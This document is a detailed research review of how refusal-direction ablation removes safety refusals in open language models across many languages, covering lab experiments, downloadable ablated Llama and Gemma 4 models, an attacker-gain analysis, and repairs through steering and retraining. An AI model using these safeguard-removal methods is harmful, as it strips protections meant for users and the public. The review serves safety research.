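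Δ = (0.998 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.751 / 0.753 = 0.997

For Bashkir, the same calculation gives 0.098 / 0.121 = 0.81, and for Tajik it gives 0.89. Of the 572 test prompts, the number the model refused fell from 69 to 13 in Bashkir and from 46 to 5 in Tajik. The English direction therefore works well in both languages, but there were very few refusals for it to remove.

Where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Bashkir one was almost exactly perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. Removing the English direction still eliminated four fifths of the Bashkir refusals. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that removing the English direction won't work in another language.

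### Directions from weakly protected languages

Ivanova also computed a direction from each of her three languages and removed it from the model. Each cell below gives the resulting compliance rate in per cent, with Δ in brackets.

| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 97.7 (0.81) | 99.1 (0.89) |
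| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.93) | 95.5 (0.94) | 89.5 (0.13) | 96.5 (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.01) | 43.9 (0.26) | 72.2 (−1.30) | 84.6 (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.30) | 71.9 (0.63) | 88.6 (0.06) | 92.0 (0.00) |

The Belarusian direction works nearly as well as the English one on English and Belarusian prompts, although the model already complied with a quarter of harmful Belarusian prompts before ablation. The Bashkir and Tajik directions work much less well, and neither removes refusals even in its own language.

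The strangest value is Bashkir's −1.30 on itself, but its size largely reflects how little headroom Bashkir has. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%, and Δ divides this fall of 15.7 points by a headroom of only 12.1 points. The same fall in Belarusian, where the headroom is 75.3 points, would have given −0.21. Δ can never exceed 1, but it can go far below −1 where the headroom is small. If the edit made the model refuse every prompt, Δ would be −7.3 in Bashkir and −0.05 in English.

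The fall in compliance is probably real, since Ivanova's 95% confidence interval after the edit is 68% to 76%, well below the starting rate. Removing the Bashkir direction led the judge to count about 90 more refusals. The direction may encode something other than refusal, or removing it may have damaged the model's Bashkir so that some answers look like refusals when translated into English.

Small headroom makes the positive values unreliable too. The Belarusian direction's Δ of 0.13 on Bashkir comes from nine prompts, and the confidence interval for compliance includes the starting rate, so the direction may have no effect.

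Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages don't reliably control refusal in any language she tested. Her figures support this for Bashkir, but less clearly for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction eliminated 63% of the Belarusian refusals, about 270 of 431, and 30% of the English ones. The Tajik direction seems to be a poor estimate of the shared signal, but it does capture some of it.

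The method is likely to estimate the refusal direction poorly when the model gives few examples of refusal. It discards harmful prompts that the model seems ready to answer and samples 128 of the rest. In Tajik, where the model refuses only 8% of harmful prompts, this filter may leave too few clear refusals for a reliable average. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction most closely resembled the English one much later in the network, and the Tajik direction somewhat earlier. Extracting all the directions at the place that suits English therefore probably put these languages at a further disadvantage.

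These results all come from one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, which may process Bashkir and Tajik differently from other model families. With only three new languages, it is also hard to separate the effect of scarce data from the peculiarities of each language.

### Refusal in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues ran a broader study, with three models and 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, the seven medium-resource ones between 0.1% and 1%, and the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) less than 0.1%.

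On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the low-resource ones, though the rates varied a good deal between models.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
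| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |

The last column matters because refusals protect people only if the model refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, and in some languages it hardly does. Qwen refused 43.5% of the harmful Yoruba prompts and 39.8% of the harmless ones. In Amharic it refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones (5.4% against 4.4%). Many of these replies probably occurred because the model couldn't cope with the language. An experiment that removes "refusals" in Yoruba may therefore remove some that had nothing to do with safety.

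The automatic judge counted garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so part of the drop in refusals in low-resource languages may be due to incoherence rather than compliance. When people checked 600 of the judge's labels in these languages, they agreed with 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had labelled a reply a refusal and the human checker had not, so the true refusal rates may be a little lower than measured.

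### Recognising harm and acting on it

Wang and colleagues attribute the much lower refusal rates in these languages to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues argue instead that the model usually detects the harm but doesn't refuse.

The main evidence that the models recognise harmful prompts in languages where they seldom refuse is that the direction Aziz and colleagues pooled from ten high-resource languages still ranks most harmful prompts above harmless ones there. The direction also affects behaviour, since removing it cut refusal of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

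An invented example shows how a model could score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones and still answer both. Suppose it refuses whenever a prompt scores above 6 along this direction. In English, harmless prompts score about 2 and harmful ones about 10, so it refuses only the harmful ones. In a low-resource language, harmless prompts score about 0 and harmful ones about 4. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the model answers every harmful prompt because none scores above 6. Adding 4 to each score would fix this by moving the harmful prompts to about 8 and the harmless ones to about 4. In English, the same addition would move harmless prompts to about 6, the edge of refusal, so the right correction depends on the language.

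The harmful and harmless prompts in PolyRefuse also differ in topic and style, which weakens this argument because a direction could rank them correctly using those differences.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, used a stricter comparison, pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure and length that differed only in the harmful words. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts well in high- and medium-resource languages, including Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. Yet the models answered many of the harmful prompts in those languages, as Aziz and colleagues would predict. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers' accuracy was close to chance in the later parts of the network, and in Guaraní the harmful and harmless activations hardly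 separated.

Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but they disagree about Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues found that harm was readable in that language, while Ifebi and colleagues found that it faded. The most likely reason is that Ifebi and colleagues used harder prompt pairs. Machine translation may also have blurred the few words that distinguished each harmful prompt from its partner, which would explain some of the failure.

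Kompella and Mahajan also used matched pairs to study Sarvam-30B, the open model for English and the major Indian languages. They trained a classifier to identify a prompt's language from the model's activations. It was right 99.6% of the time near the start of the network, 40% in the middle and 96% near the end, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle of the network thus carries relatively little information about language, and that is also where the harm direction is nearly the same in English and the Indian languages.

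The change that accompanies a refusal is nearly perpendicular to this direction and comes later. To see how detection leads to refusal, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once, in the middle of the network, while the model processed a prompt. Refusal words became more likely at first, but the effect faded within a few layers and was gone by the output. The refusal rate reached the 65% mentioned earlier only when they added the direction at every step of the reply, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. The harm signal seems to influence refusal gradually, as the model writes its reply.

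Kompella and Mahajan also found a possible reason for the differences between languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with a few of its many specialised subnetworks, or experts. They listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly associated with harmful prompts in each language. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language in the middle of the network, but at most two by the end. A model could therefore detect harm with shared parts of the network and then produce the refusal with parts that differ between languages, some of them poorly trained. This is only a correlation, but the same pattern of overlap appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model that complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

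None of this shows that ablation would fail in Sarvam-30B. Kompella and Mahajan tested only changes meant to increase refusal, and a direction can control refusal without being parallel to the change it eventually causes.

The evidence suggests that in languages a model handles moderately well, such as Hindi, it usually detects the harm in a request but does not refuse. In the languages with the least data, it may not detect the harm clearly. Oppong and colleagues saw signs of both among African languages. Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had evidently understood the request. In Amharic, models repeated the prompt or produced corrupted script, which is little evidence that they understood it at all.

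### What ablation adds for an attacker

In Ivanova's experiment, removing the English refusal direction increased the number of non-refusals out of 572 by about 430 in Belarusian, 56 in Bashkir and 41 in Tajik. The unedited model already did not refuse nine times out of ten in Tajik.

The extra replies are also less likely to be useful. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four unmodified open models 100 harmful prompts in Somali and separated substantive answers from unclear ones, such as replies that were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. Dahir, a native speaker, then gave each model 50 harmless Somali prompts and recorded how often its reply was helpful.

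| Model | Refused | Substantive answer | Unclear | Helpful on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 12 | 81 | 2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 5 | 4 | 91 | 2% |

Even the "substantive" answers were mostly poor. Only nine of the 30 were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma. Three of the models ran in compressed form, which may have made their Somali worse.

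These figures give a rough estimate of what ablation would add. Llama refused seven prompts, and about one in eight of its other replies was substantive. If the seven refusals became replies of the same quality, an attacker would gain about one more substantive answer. Gemma refused 60 prompts, and a quarter of its other replies were substantive, so the gain would be about 15. Ablation helps an attacker most where a model refuses reliably and writes the language well enough to be useful. Of these four models, only Gemma comes close to meeting both conditions in Somali.

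Models may also fail to understand harmful requests in low-resource languages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of harmful requests in English, but of only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. When the models understood a request, their replies were harmful about as often in those languages as in English (71.0% against 67.9%). When they did not understand it, their replies were harmful less often than in English (53.7% against 63.8%). A model can therefore give fewer harmful replies in a low-resource language because it is less capable, without refusing more often.

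This protection won't last as models improve. The other models in the same study identified between 60.1% and 94.7% of the goals in the lower-resource languages. The unedited model becomes more dangerous if its Tajik improves faster than its ability to refuse in Tajik, while ablation has more refusal to remove if both improve.

An attacker who wants text in a weakly protected language can get around the model's poor command of it by asking an ablated model in English, where its answers are best, and translating the reply. For Tajik or Somali, removing the English refusals may well matter more than removing the few that the model makes in those languages.

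### Using the direction to restore refusal

Adding the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse more, so the vector that an attacker removes can also be used to fix weak refusal. When Ivanova added the English direction to the unmodified model, compliance fell from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. She rightly describes the effect in Bashkir and Tajik as partial, but the model went from refusing about one harmful prompt in ten in those languages to refusing more than half.

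However, adding the direction to every prompt makes the model refuse harmless requests as well. Aziz and colleagues therefore built a gate that determines for each prompt whether to add it. The gate measures the prompt's activation along ten directions derived from the high-resource languages. A small classifier turns these measurements into a score, which the gate compares with a threshold set for the prompt's language. If the score is higher, the gate adds the harmfulness direction to the activations. Otherwise it removes the direction, which makes an unnecessary refusal less likely. The method changes none of the model's weights.

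They measured selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. They compared the gate with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, after adapting all three with the same data, which included 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. The figures are averages over three models and six low-resource languages.

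| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Gate by Aziz and colleagues | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

The gate had the best selectivity in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. But the baselines are weak here, since CAST does no better than the unmodified model and AdaSteer does much worse, so the unmodified model is a more informative comparison. The gate raised selectivity by about 20 points over the unmodified model, which closed roughly two fifths of the gap to high-resource languages, where the same models score about 87. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed.

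Examples in the target language matter more for some models than for others. When the team set the gate using only high-resource languages, selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6 in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but fell from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama. Adding the 64 target-language examples raised Llama's selectivity to 41.5.

The harmful prompts that the models still answered are evidence in the dispute about recognition. In Gemma, the gate had misclassified 94% of them as harmless, so the remaining problem was mostly recognition. In Qwen, the gate had correctly flagged 68% of them and added the direction, but the model answered anyway. Of all the harmful prompts in Amharic, the most extreme case, the gate flagged 84% but Qwen refused only 32%. Moving a threshold can't fix that, and further training in the language may be the only remedy.

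The method was tuned on translated English prompts, so testing it only on more of them would be too easy. The team also tested it on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Refusal rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. IndoSafety has no harmless prompts, so this test didn't measure how many ordinary requests the models would have refused.

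That omission can hide a complete failure, as *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) illustrates. Faruna used a direction from English prompts alone and raised every activation that fell below a chosen level along it, with no gate to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Mistral 7B, this increased refusal of harmful prompts in Igala, a Nigerian language, by 75 points, while the model refused only 6% of harmless prompts. In Llama 3 8B, refusal of harmful prompts in Igala rose by 81 points, but the model also refused every harmless prompt.

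Faruna's most impressive figures come from Llama 3.1 70B, where refusal rose by 96 to 100 points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa. Faruna didn't measure how often that model refused harmless prompts, but in Yoruba and Igala its output on them shifted by more than the study's limit. The model may have started refusing everything, as the smaller Llama did.

A manual check of 128 replies found that most of those counted as refusals in the smaller models were expressions of uncertainty about the language. The larger model's refusals were mostly genuine. Faruna also reports that the English direction reduced refusal in Arabic. This result is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, and the initial refusal rates differ too much for a fair comparison. Faruna recorded 11% refusal of harmful Arabic prompts in Qwen 2.5 7B, while Aziz and colleagues recorded 82.5%.

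Kompella and Mahajan found a different repair for Sarvam-30B. One component late in the network was suppressing refusals, and when they halved its output, the model refused 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered. It wrongly refused one of 35 harmless prompts, and a standard measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text rose by 9%. Amplifying the component that promotes refusal was much less effective and degraded the text. Weakening the corresponding component in Qwen3-30B-A3B also did little harm to that model's fluency, but they don't report that it restored refusals.

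All these repairs require access to the model's activations or weights, so those who run open models as a service for speakers of Khmer, Yoruba or Hindi are best placed to use them. They can improve refusal with a few dozen examples, whereas retraining would require data that hardly exists. Anyone who downloads the weights to misuse them can leave the repair out.

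## Ablated models published online, tested in Europe's languages and beyond

Wang et al. and Ivanova edited models themselves, removing a direction they had selected for its effect on refusal. Most people who want an ablated model download one that somebody else has made. Its publisher may have used a different edit, started from a model that others had altered, or trained the result further, and may have explained little of this. Two studies from 2026 tested such models. One tested two Llama models in twelve European languages, and the other tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

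### Two ablated Llama models in twelve languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. They class the first six as high-resource and the last six as low-resource, although even Latvian has far more text available than Yoruba or Tajik. A language model wrote the requests in each language from a list of crimes in 14 categories, such as fraud, hate and weapons. Some requests are disguised with slang, role-play or a false claim of authority. Each language has 1,400 test prompts.

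A classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the attack success rate is the share labelled unsafe. Across the twelve languages, the official Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 10.25%, and the ablated version averaged 59.38%. At 70 billion parameters, the official model averaged 3.01% and the ablated one 67.93%. (An appendix table gives the official 70B model an average of 11.29%, but the twelve language figures in that table average 3.9%, so 3.01% is more credible.) The larger model gave fewer unsafe replies than the smaller one before ablation but more afterwards, as would be expected if ablation removes refusals and leaves the ability to answer intact.

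The rates for individual languages differ widely from the averages. The ablated 70B model gave harmful answers to 88.93% of the Polish prompts, 81.14% of the English ones and 49.80% of the German ones. German has more training text than Polish, so the amount of training text doesn't explain the order.

Part of the spread between languages may come from the prompts. PolyRefuse has the same requests in every language, whereas the RefusEU requests share topics but not wording. When the team tested one model for writing prompts, 98% of its English prompts, 97% of its Polish ones and 62% of its Czech ones were unsafe. A researcher later checked 100 samples from the dataset in each language and found nearly all the requests dangerous, but those in some languages could still be more explicit than in others.

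The judge's accuracy could also vary by language. The dataset includes harmful answers for use in training, chosen because at least one of two safety classifiers had flagged them. The researcher who checked the samples considered 96 of 100 Polish answers dangerous, but only 57 of 100 German ones, and another 28 of the German answers didn't address the question. If the classifier in the main test made similar mistakes, the true German rate is well below 50%.

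The languages rank differently on other tests. The team ran the ablated 8B model on two multilingual collections of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. On RTP-LX, its attack success rate was 31.0% in Spanish and 8.0% in English. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, the rates for all eight languages were between 18.1% and 20.4%, with English the highest. The RefusEU figures are therefore not a stable ranking of how vulnerable each language is.

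A reply that a classifier labels unsafe may still be badly written. On harmless tasks in the six lower-resource languages, the ablated 70B model scored 4.0 out of 5 for fluency and the ablated 8B model scored 2.0. (The tables for fluency and correctness list identical 8B scores in these languages, so one of them is probably a copying error.) The official 8B model scored 2.5 for fluency, so most of the weakness existed before ablation. The ablated 8B model also answered about a quarter of the Slovak prompts in another language, while the 70B model almost always replied in the language of the prompt. The larger model is therefore the more serious concern for harmful text in Slovak or Latvian.

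### What else had changed in these models

Neither ablated model is simply the official release with a direction removed.

The 8B model began as a merge of nine community variants of Llama 3, listed in Hugging Face's model card for its ancestor (2024). The maker combined their weights, aiming for a high score on a knowledge test. The maker then ablated the merged model and, according to Hugging Face's card for the finished version, trained it further to recover the performance lost to ablation. The extra training seems to have worked. On one set of benchmarks, the merged model averaged 55.87 before ablation, 55.06 after it and 55.87 after the extra training. Its TruthfulQA score, which ablation tends to lower, fell from 59.1 to 57.5 after ablation and rose to 59.4 after the extra training.

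Isolating the effect of ablation therefore requires a comparison with the merged model just before the edit, rather than with the official Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody has reported how often that merged model refuses in these twelve languages. Merging may have weakened its refusals, since several of the models merged into it were fine-tuned for creative writing or conversation. The later training could have moved the refusal rate in either direction. The 49-point rise is the difference between two models that people can download, and ablation accounts for only an unknown part of it.

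According to the 70B model's Hugging Face card, its maker compared the weights of an ablated Llama 3 with those of the original, extracted a compressed version of the difference and applied it to Llama 3.1. The maker never computed a refusal direction on Llama 3.1 itself, yet the edit raised the attack success rate from 3% to 68%. Whatever the edit disables must have stayed in much the same place from one release to the next, at least in this family. A developer who improves a model without changing how it refuses may leave the new release open to an edit that already exists for the old one.

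The publishers don't say which language the directions came from. The Hugging Face card for an earlier version of the Llama 3 edit cites the method of Arditi and colleagues, who used English prompts, so English is the likely source for the 70B model. According to the same card, the model may still refuse or lecture the user, which fits the remaining third of safe replies. These results are good evidence that downloadable ablated models answer harmful requests in many European languages. They are weaker than the laboratory experiments as evidence that an English direction transfers to those languages, because outsiders cannot confirm where the direction came from or separate its effect from everything else.

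### Retraining an ablated model to refuse

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the two ablated models to refuse again, using direct preference optimisation. This method shows a model a request with a preferred and a rejected reply, and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Every preferred reply was a refusal, and every rejected reply was an answer that the classifiers had flagged. The training data has 2,889 such examples in each language.

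Training on the English examples alone brought the mean attack success rate on RefusEU down to 2.52% for the 8B model, below the official model's 10.25%, and to 5.12% for the 70B model. In Latvian, the official 8B model gave harmful answers to about 35% of the prompts, and the retrained one to 6%. The retrained 70B model remained weak in Slovenian, where its rate was 19.80%, about twice that of the official model.

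The team then retrained the 8B model on one language at a time and tested each version in all twelve. Each mean rate below is the average of the team's twelve figures for that version. The last two columns cover only the Slovak prompts.

| Training language | Mean attack success rate | Attack success rate in Slovak | Slovak prompts answered in Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5% | 3.6% | 23% |
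| French | 3.5% | 1.9% | 8% |
| German | 5.8% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Polish | 8.1% | 8.5% | 27% |
| Italian | 10.8% | 25.3% | 79% |
| Slovak | 11.2% | 5.0% | 48% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 23.7% | 71% |
| Latvian | 20.8% | 18.4% | 16% |

English was the best single language to train on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that English refusals don't carry over to other languages. However, the last column shows that after training in English or French, the 8B model stopped answering most Slovak prompts in Slovak. It had probably learned to respond to anything suspicious with a stock refusal in a language it knew better. The models that kept replying in Slovak after Italian or Portuguese training gave many more harmful answers. French training made replies to Slovenian prompts slightly safer than Slovenian training did (1.4% against 1.6%), but only 3% of those replies were in Slovenian.

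Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusals transfer better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Some of their figures support this. Training in Slovak left the rate for Czech at 4.6%, lower than for any other language, including Slovak itself. But training in French, a much more distant relative of Czech, left it at 1.9%. Language switching affects the rates in this small model so strongly that any effect of relatedness is hard to detect.

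The team also tested gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It refuses harmful requests in almost any language with the same English sentence, and its rate of harmful answers is at most 2% in all twelve languages. A Slovak speaker may not understand why the model declined, but gets no harmful answer. It would be more worrying if the retrained models also refused harmless requests or answered them in English.

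The remaining experiments compared mixtures of training languages. The balanced mixture covered all twelve, and another left English out. The toxicity tests and the language check below used the 8B model, and the last column shows results for the 70B model.

| Training data | RTP-LX attack success | PolygloToxicityPrompts attack success | Replies in the prompt's language (8B) | Correctness on harmless tasks, lower-resource languages (70B, out of 5) |
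|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ablated model) | 18.1% | 19.3% | 91% | 4.15 |
| English only | 1.0% | 3.0% | 69% | 3.48 |
| Balanced | 2.2% | 3.0% | 68% | 3.31 |
| Without English | 1.6% | 3.3% | 71% | 3.71 |
| High-resource languages only | 1.6% | 2.5% | 82% | 3.55 |

On these measures, the balanced mixture was no better than English alone. Leaving English out made the results only slightly worse, so English examples aren't necessary for restoring refusal either. Almost any set of refusals in languages the model knows well produced most of the effect.

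The last column may indicate over-refusal. In the 70B model, English-only training raised fluency in the lower-resource languages from 4.01 to 4.46, while correctness fell from 4.15 to 3.48. If the model had begun to refuse harmless requests, a judge would see well-written replies that fail to do the task. This explanation is a guess, but a plausible one, because every example in the training data taught the model to refuse. Multiple-choice knowledge scores barely moved, but such tests can miss over-refusal because the model only has to pick an option.

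The team concludes that English training alone does not ensure safety in other languages. This is literally true, since the 70B model still gave harmful answers to one in five Slovenian prompts. For the 8B model, however, "insufficient" understates the effect of English training. It worked better than training in any other single language and left the model safer on average than the official release, although partly by making it switch languages.

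Another reason not to generalise from this experiment is that an ablated model has already learned to refuse in every language its developer covered. It may still detect harm in Slovenian and need only a new link between detection and refusal, which English examples could supply. A model that never learned to refuse in Slovenian might benefit less from the same English data. The experiment therefore favoured English data, yet gaps remained, and those gaps support the team's conclusion better than the average rates do.

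Retraining also takes far more computing power than ablation. The 70B runs used six servers with four high-end graphics processors each. Anyone who obtained the retrained weights could try ablating them again.

### Gemma 4 at three sizes

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, and within 48 hours one publisher had put ablated versions of all four sizes online. *The most-jailbroken open Gemma 4 model* (Pardo, 2026), published in a single-author newsletter, tested three of them: E2B and E4B, which have about 2.3 and 4.5 billion effective parameters, and a model with 31 billion. Pardo left out the fourth, a mixture-of-experts model, so that the comparison would vary only in size and not also in architecture. The publisher had ablated all the models with the same recipe, using a refusal direction that Pardo describes as derived from English.

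The test used 100 harmful English prompts, translated into Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese, German, Arabic and Hindi. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, labelled each reply as complied, refused or partial. Only full compliance counted, which matters for Gemma 4 because it often begins to help and then refuses after a few sentences.

Pardo also computed a refusal direction for each language in the unedited models and compared all 21 pairs.

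| | E2B | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance before ablation | 4.1% | 10.7% | 13.1% |
| Compliance after ablation | 42.9% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Smallest and largest gain in any language (points) | 34–41 | 55–64 | 47–59 |
| Mean cosine similarity between languages | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Mean separation (silhouette score) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

No language exceeded 74% at any size. Pardo's main claim is that the edit works best on the middle-sized model, which is small enough to run on a good phone.

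E2B clearly complied less than the other two models, but the data don't establish a peak at E4B. Pardo puts the standard error of each seven-language mean at about 1.8 points, which makes the error of a difference between two means about 2.5 points. The gap between E4B and 31B is 3.7 points, only one and a half times that. These errors are also underestimates, because the seven languages use translations of the same 100 prompts and the 700 replies are therefore not independent. E4B had the higher rate in four languages and 31B in three.

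The claim that Hindi resists the edit is even weaker. With 100 prompts, each rate has a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way. Hindi's 39% in E2B is only eight points below the highest rate, 47% for Spanish, so the difference could easily be chance. Pardo is right, though, that nothing in these data suggests Hindi is especially vulnerable.

The starting rates of 4 to 13% are also hard to interpret. The prompts come from BeaverTails, a collection that labels each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe. A harmless question with an unsafe answer gets the unsafe label, so some of Pardo's "harmful" prompts may be harmless questions that any model should answer.

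### Did ten harmless prompts spoil the directions?

For each direction, Pardo averaged over 100 harmful prompts but only ten harmless ones, so sampling noise may have lowered the cosines.

Suppose the two groups of activations lie a distance d apart and each scatters around its own average by a typical distance σ. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two prompts from the same group are then about √2σ apart, and two from different groups about √(d² + 2σ²). The silhouette score is one minus the ratio of these distances:

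1 − √2σ / √(d² + 2σ²) = 0.26

This is the score for E4B, and solving for the distance gives d² ≈ 1.65σ². An average over n prompts has a squared error of about σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a squared error of

σ²/100 + σ²/10 = 0.11σ²

If two languages had exactly the same true direction and independent errors, the measured cosine would be about

1.65 / (1.65 + 0.11) ≈ 0.94

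Noise from the ten harmless prompts would therefore lower a perfect similarity only to about 0.94, far above 0.37. This estimate assumes equal scatter in both groups and ordinary straight-line distances, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor for the true directions to be parallel. A more serious problem with the small sample is that ten prompts cover few topics, so the direction may partly encode the topics of those prompts.

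The layer at which Pardo measured each direction could matter more. Pardo extracted each language's direction "at the layer where it is strongest". If that layer differs between languages, low cosines are almost inevitable, because models represent the same thing differently at different layers. Pardo also ran all the models in 4-bit form, which saves memory by storing the weights at lower precision. This adds error to the activations, although it affected the unedited and ablated models alike.

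Pardo exaggerates how parallel the seven directions in E4B are, describing them as arrows pointing "almost the same way" when a cosine of 0.37 corresponds to an angle of 68 degrees. Pardo also calls E2B's cosine the lowest, although the 31B model's is lower, and writes that removing one direction from E2B ends refusal in only one language, although compliance rose by at least 34 points in all seven in Pardo's results.

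Pardo suggests that the edit has the largest effect in E4B because the languages share a direction most closely in that model, but acknowledges thinking of this explanation after seeing the data. With only three models, two unrelated measures would peak in the same model a third of the time. The other two models also contradict the explanation, since the 31B model has the lowest cosine but its compliance after ablation is over 20 points higher than E2B's.

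### Why refusal fell in all seven languages

The edit evidently removed something that all seven languages, including English, use, because the gains at each model size differ by no more than 12 points between the most and least affected languages. If each language depended on its own measured direction, removing the English one should have affected English far more than the rest. Another language's direction, at a cosine of 0.37 with the English one, would keep 93% of its length.

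Low cosines between pairs of languages can conceal a common direction. Suppose each language's direction s is a mixture of a shared part u and a part v that belongs to that language alone:

s = √c·u + √(1 − c)·v

All of these have length one, and u and the various v are perpendicular to one another. Only the shared parts overlap, so the cosine between any two languages' directions is c, and the cosine between each language's direction and the shared direction is √c. For E4B, c is 0.37 and √c is 0.61, so each language's direction is considerably closer to the shared direction than to any other language's. If later layers respond only to the shared part, an edit that removes it will reduce refusal in every language by a similar amount.

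This assumes that the publisher's direction lies close to u, which nobody has checked. Pardo's cosines are for directions Pardo computed from different prompts, and the publisher may have removed a rather different direction. Comparing the published weights with the originals would show what was removed.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for eleven categories of refusal, including crime, hate speech, professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any one of the eleven made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and nearly as many harmless ones. The team traced this effect to components that all the categories share.

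Removing the directions had much less uniform results. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction eliminated at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, but removing a direction computed from all eleven categories eliminated 81%. Joad and colleagues studied categories, not languages, so the parallel is only suggestive, but it indicates that the variety of prompts used to compute a direction can matter a great deal. A publisher who used a broad English set may have captured the shared part well, whereas one who used a narrow set could leave many refusals in place in every language.

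### Why the rates are lower than in the laboratory

Wang and colleagues reported compliance of nearly 90% or more after removing German, Chinese or Thai directions, while neither study of published models reached an average of 70%. The gap is smaller if the comparison is with Wang and colleagues' English direction, which is a closer match and, by Pardo's reading, gave 70 to 90% for several models. Poor transfer between languages is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because compliance in English was also well below 90%, reaching 81% in the ablated 70B Llama and at most 74% in Gemma 4. The studies also differ in almost every other respect.

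| | Wang and colleagues | Krasnodębska and colleagues | Pardo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Yi | Variants of Llama 3 and 3.1 | Gemma 4, in 4-bit form |
| Edit | Their own, selected for its effect | Published, combined with other changes | Published, one recipe |
| Test prompts per language | 572, translated | 1,400, written in each language | 100, translated |
| Judge | WildGuard, reading English translations | Safety classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
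| What counts | Any reply that isn't a refusal | A harmful reply | Full compliance only |

The last row alone could account for much of the difference. Young had a second classifier examine the replies of ablated models that WildGuard had not labelled as refusals, and it judged 75.1% of them harmful. At that proportion, a 90% compliance rate corresponds to an attack success rate of 0.90 × 0.751 = 68%, which is what Krasnodębska and colleagues found for the 70B model. In Ivanova's Belarusian experiment, however, about 91% of the non-refusals were harmful, which would give an attack success rate of 82%. The stricter measure therefore explains somewhere between a third and all of the gap for the 70B Llama.

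Pardo's measure is stricter than non-refusal in a different way, since it excludes partial answers. Wang and colleagues' judge had only two labels, so many replies that start helpfully and end with a warning would have counted as compliance. Pardo doesn't report how many replies were partial, so one rate can't be converted into the other.

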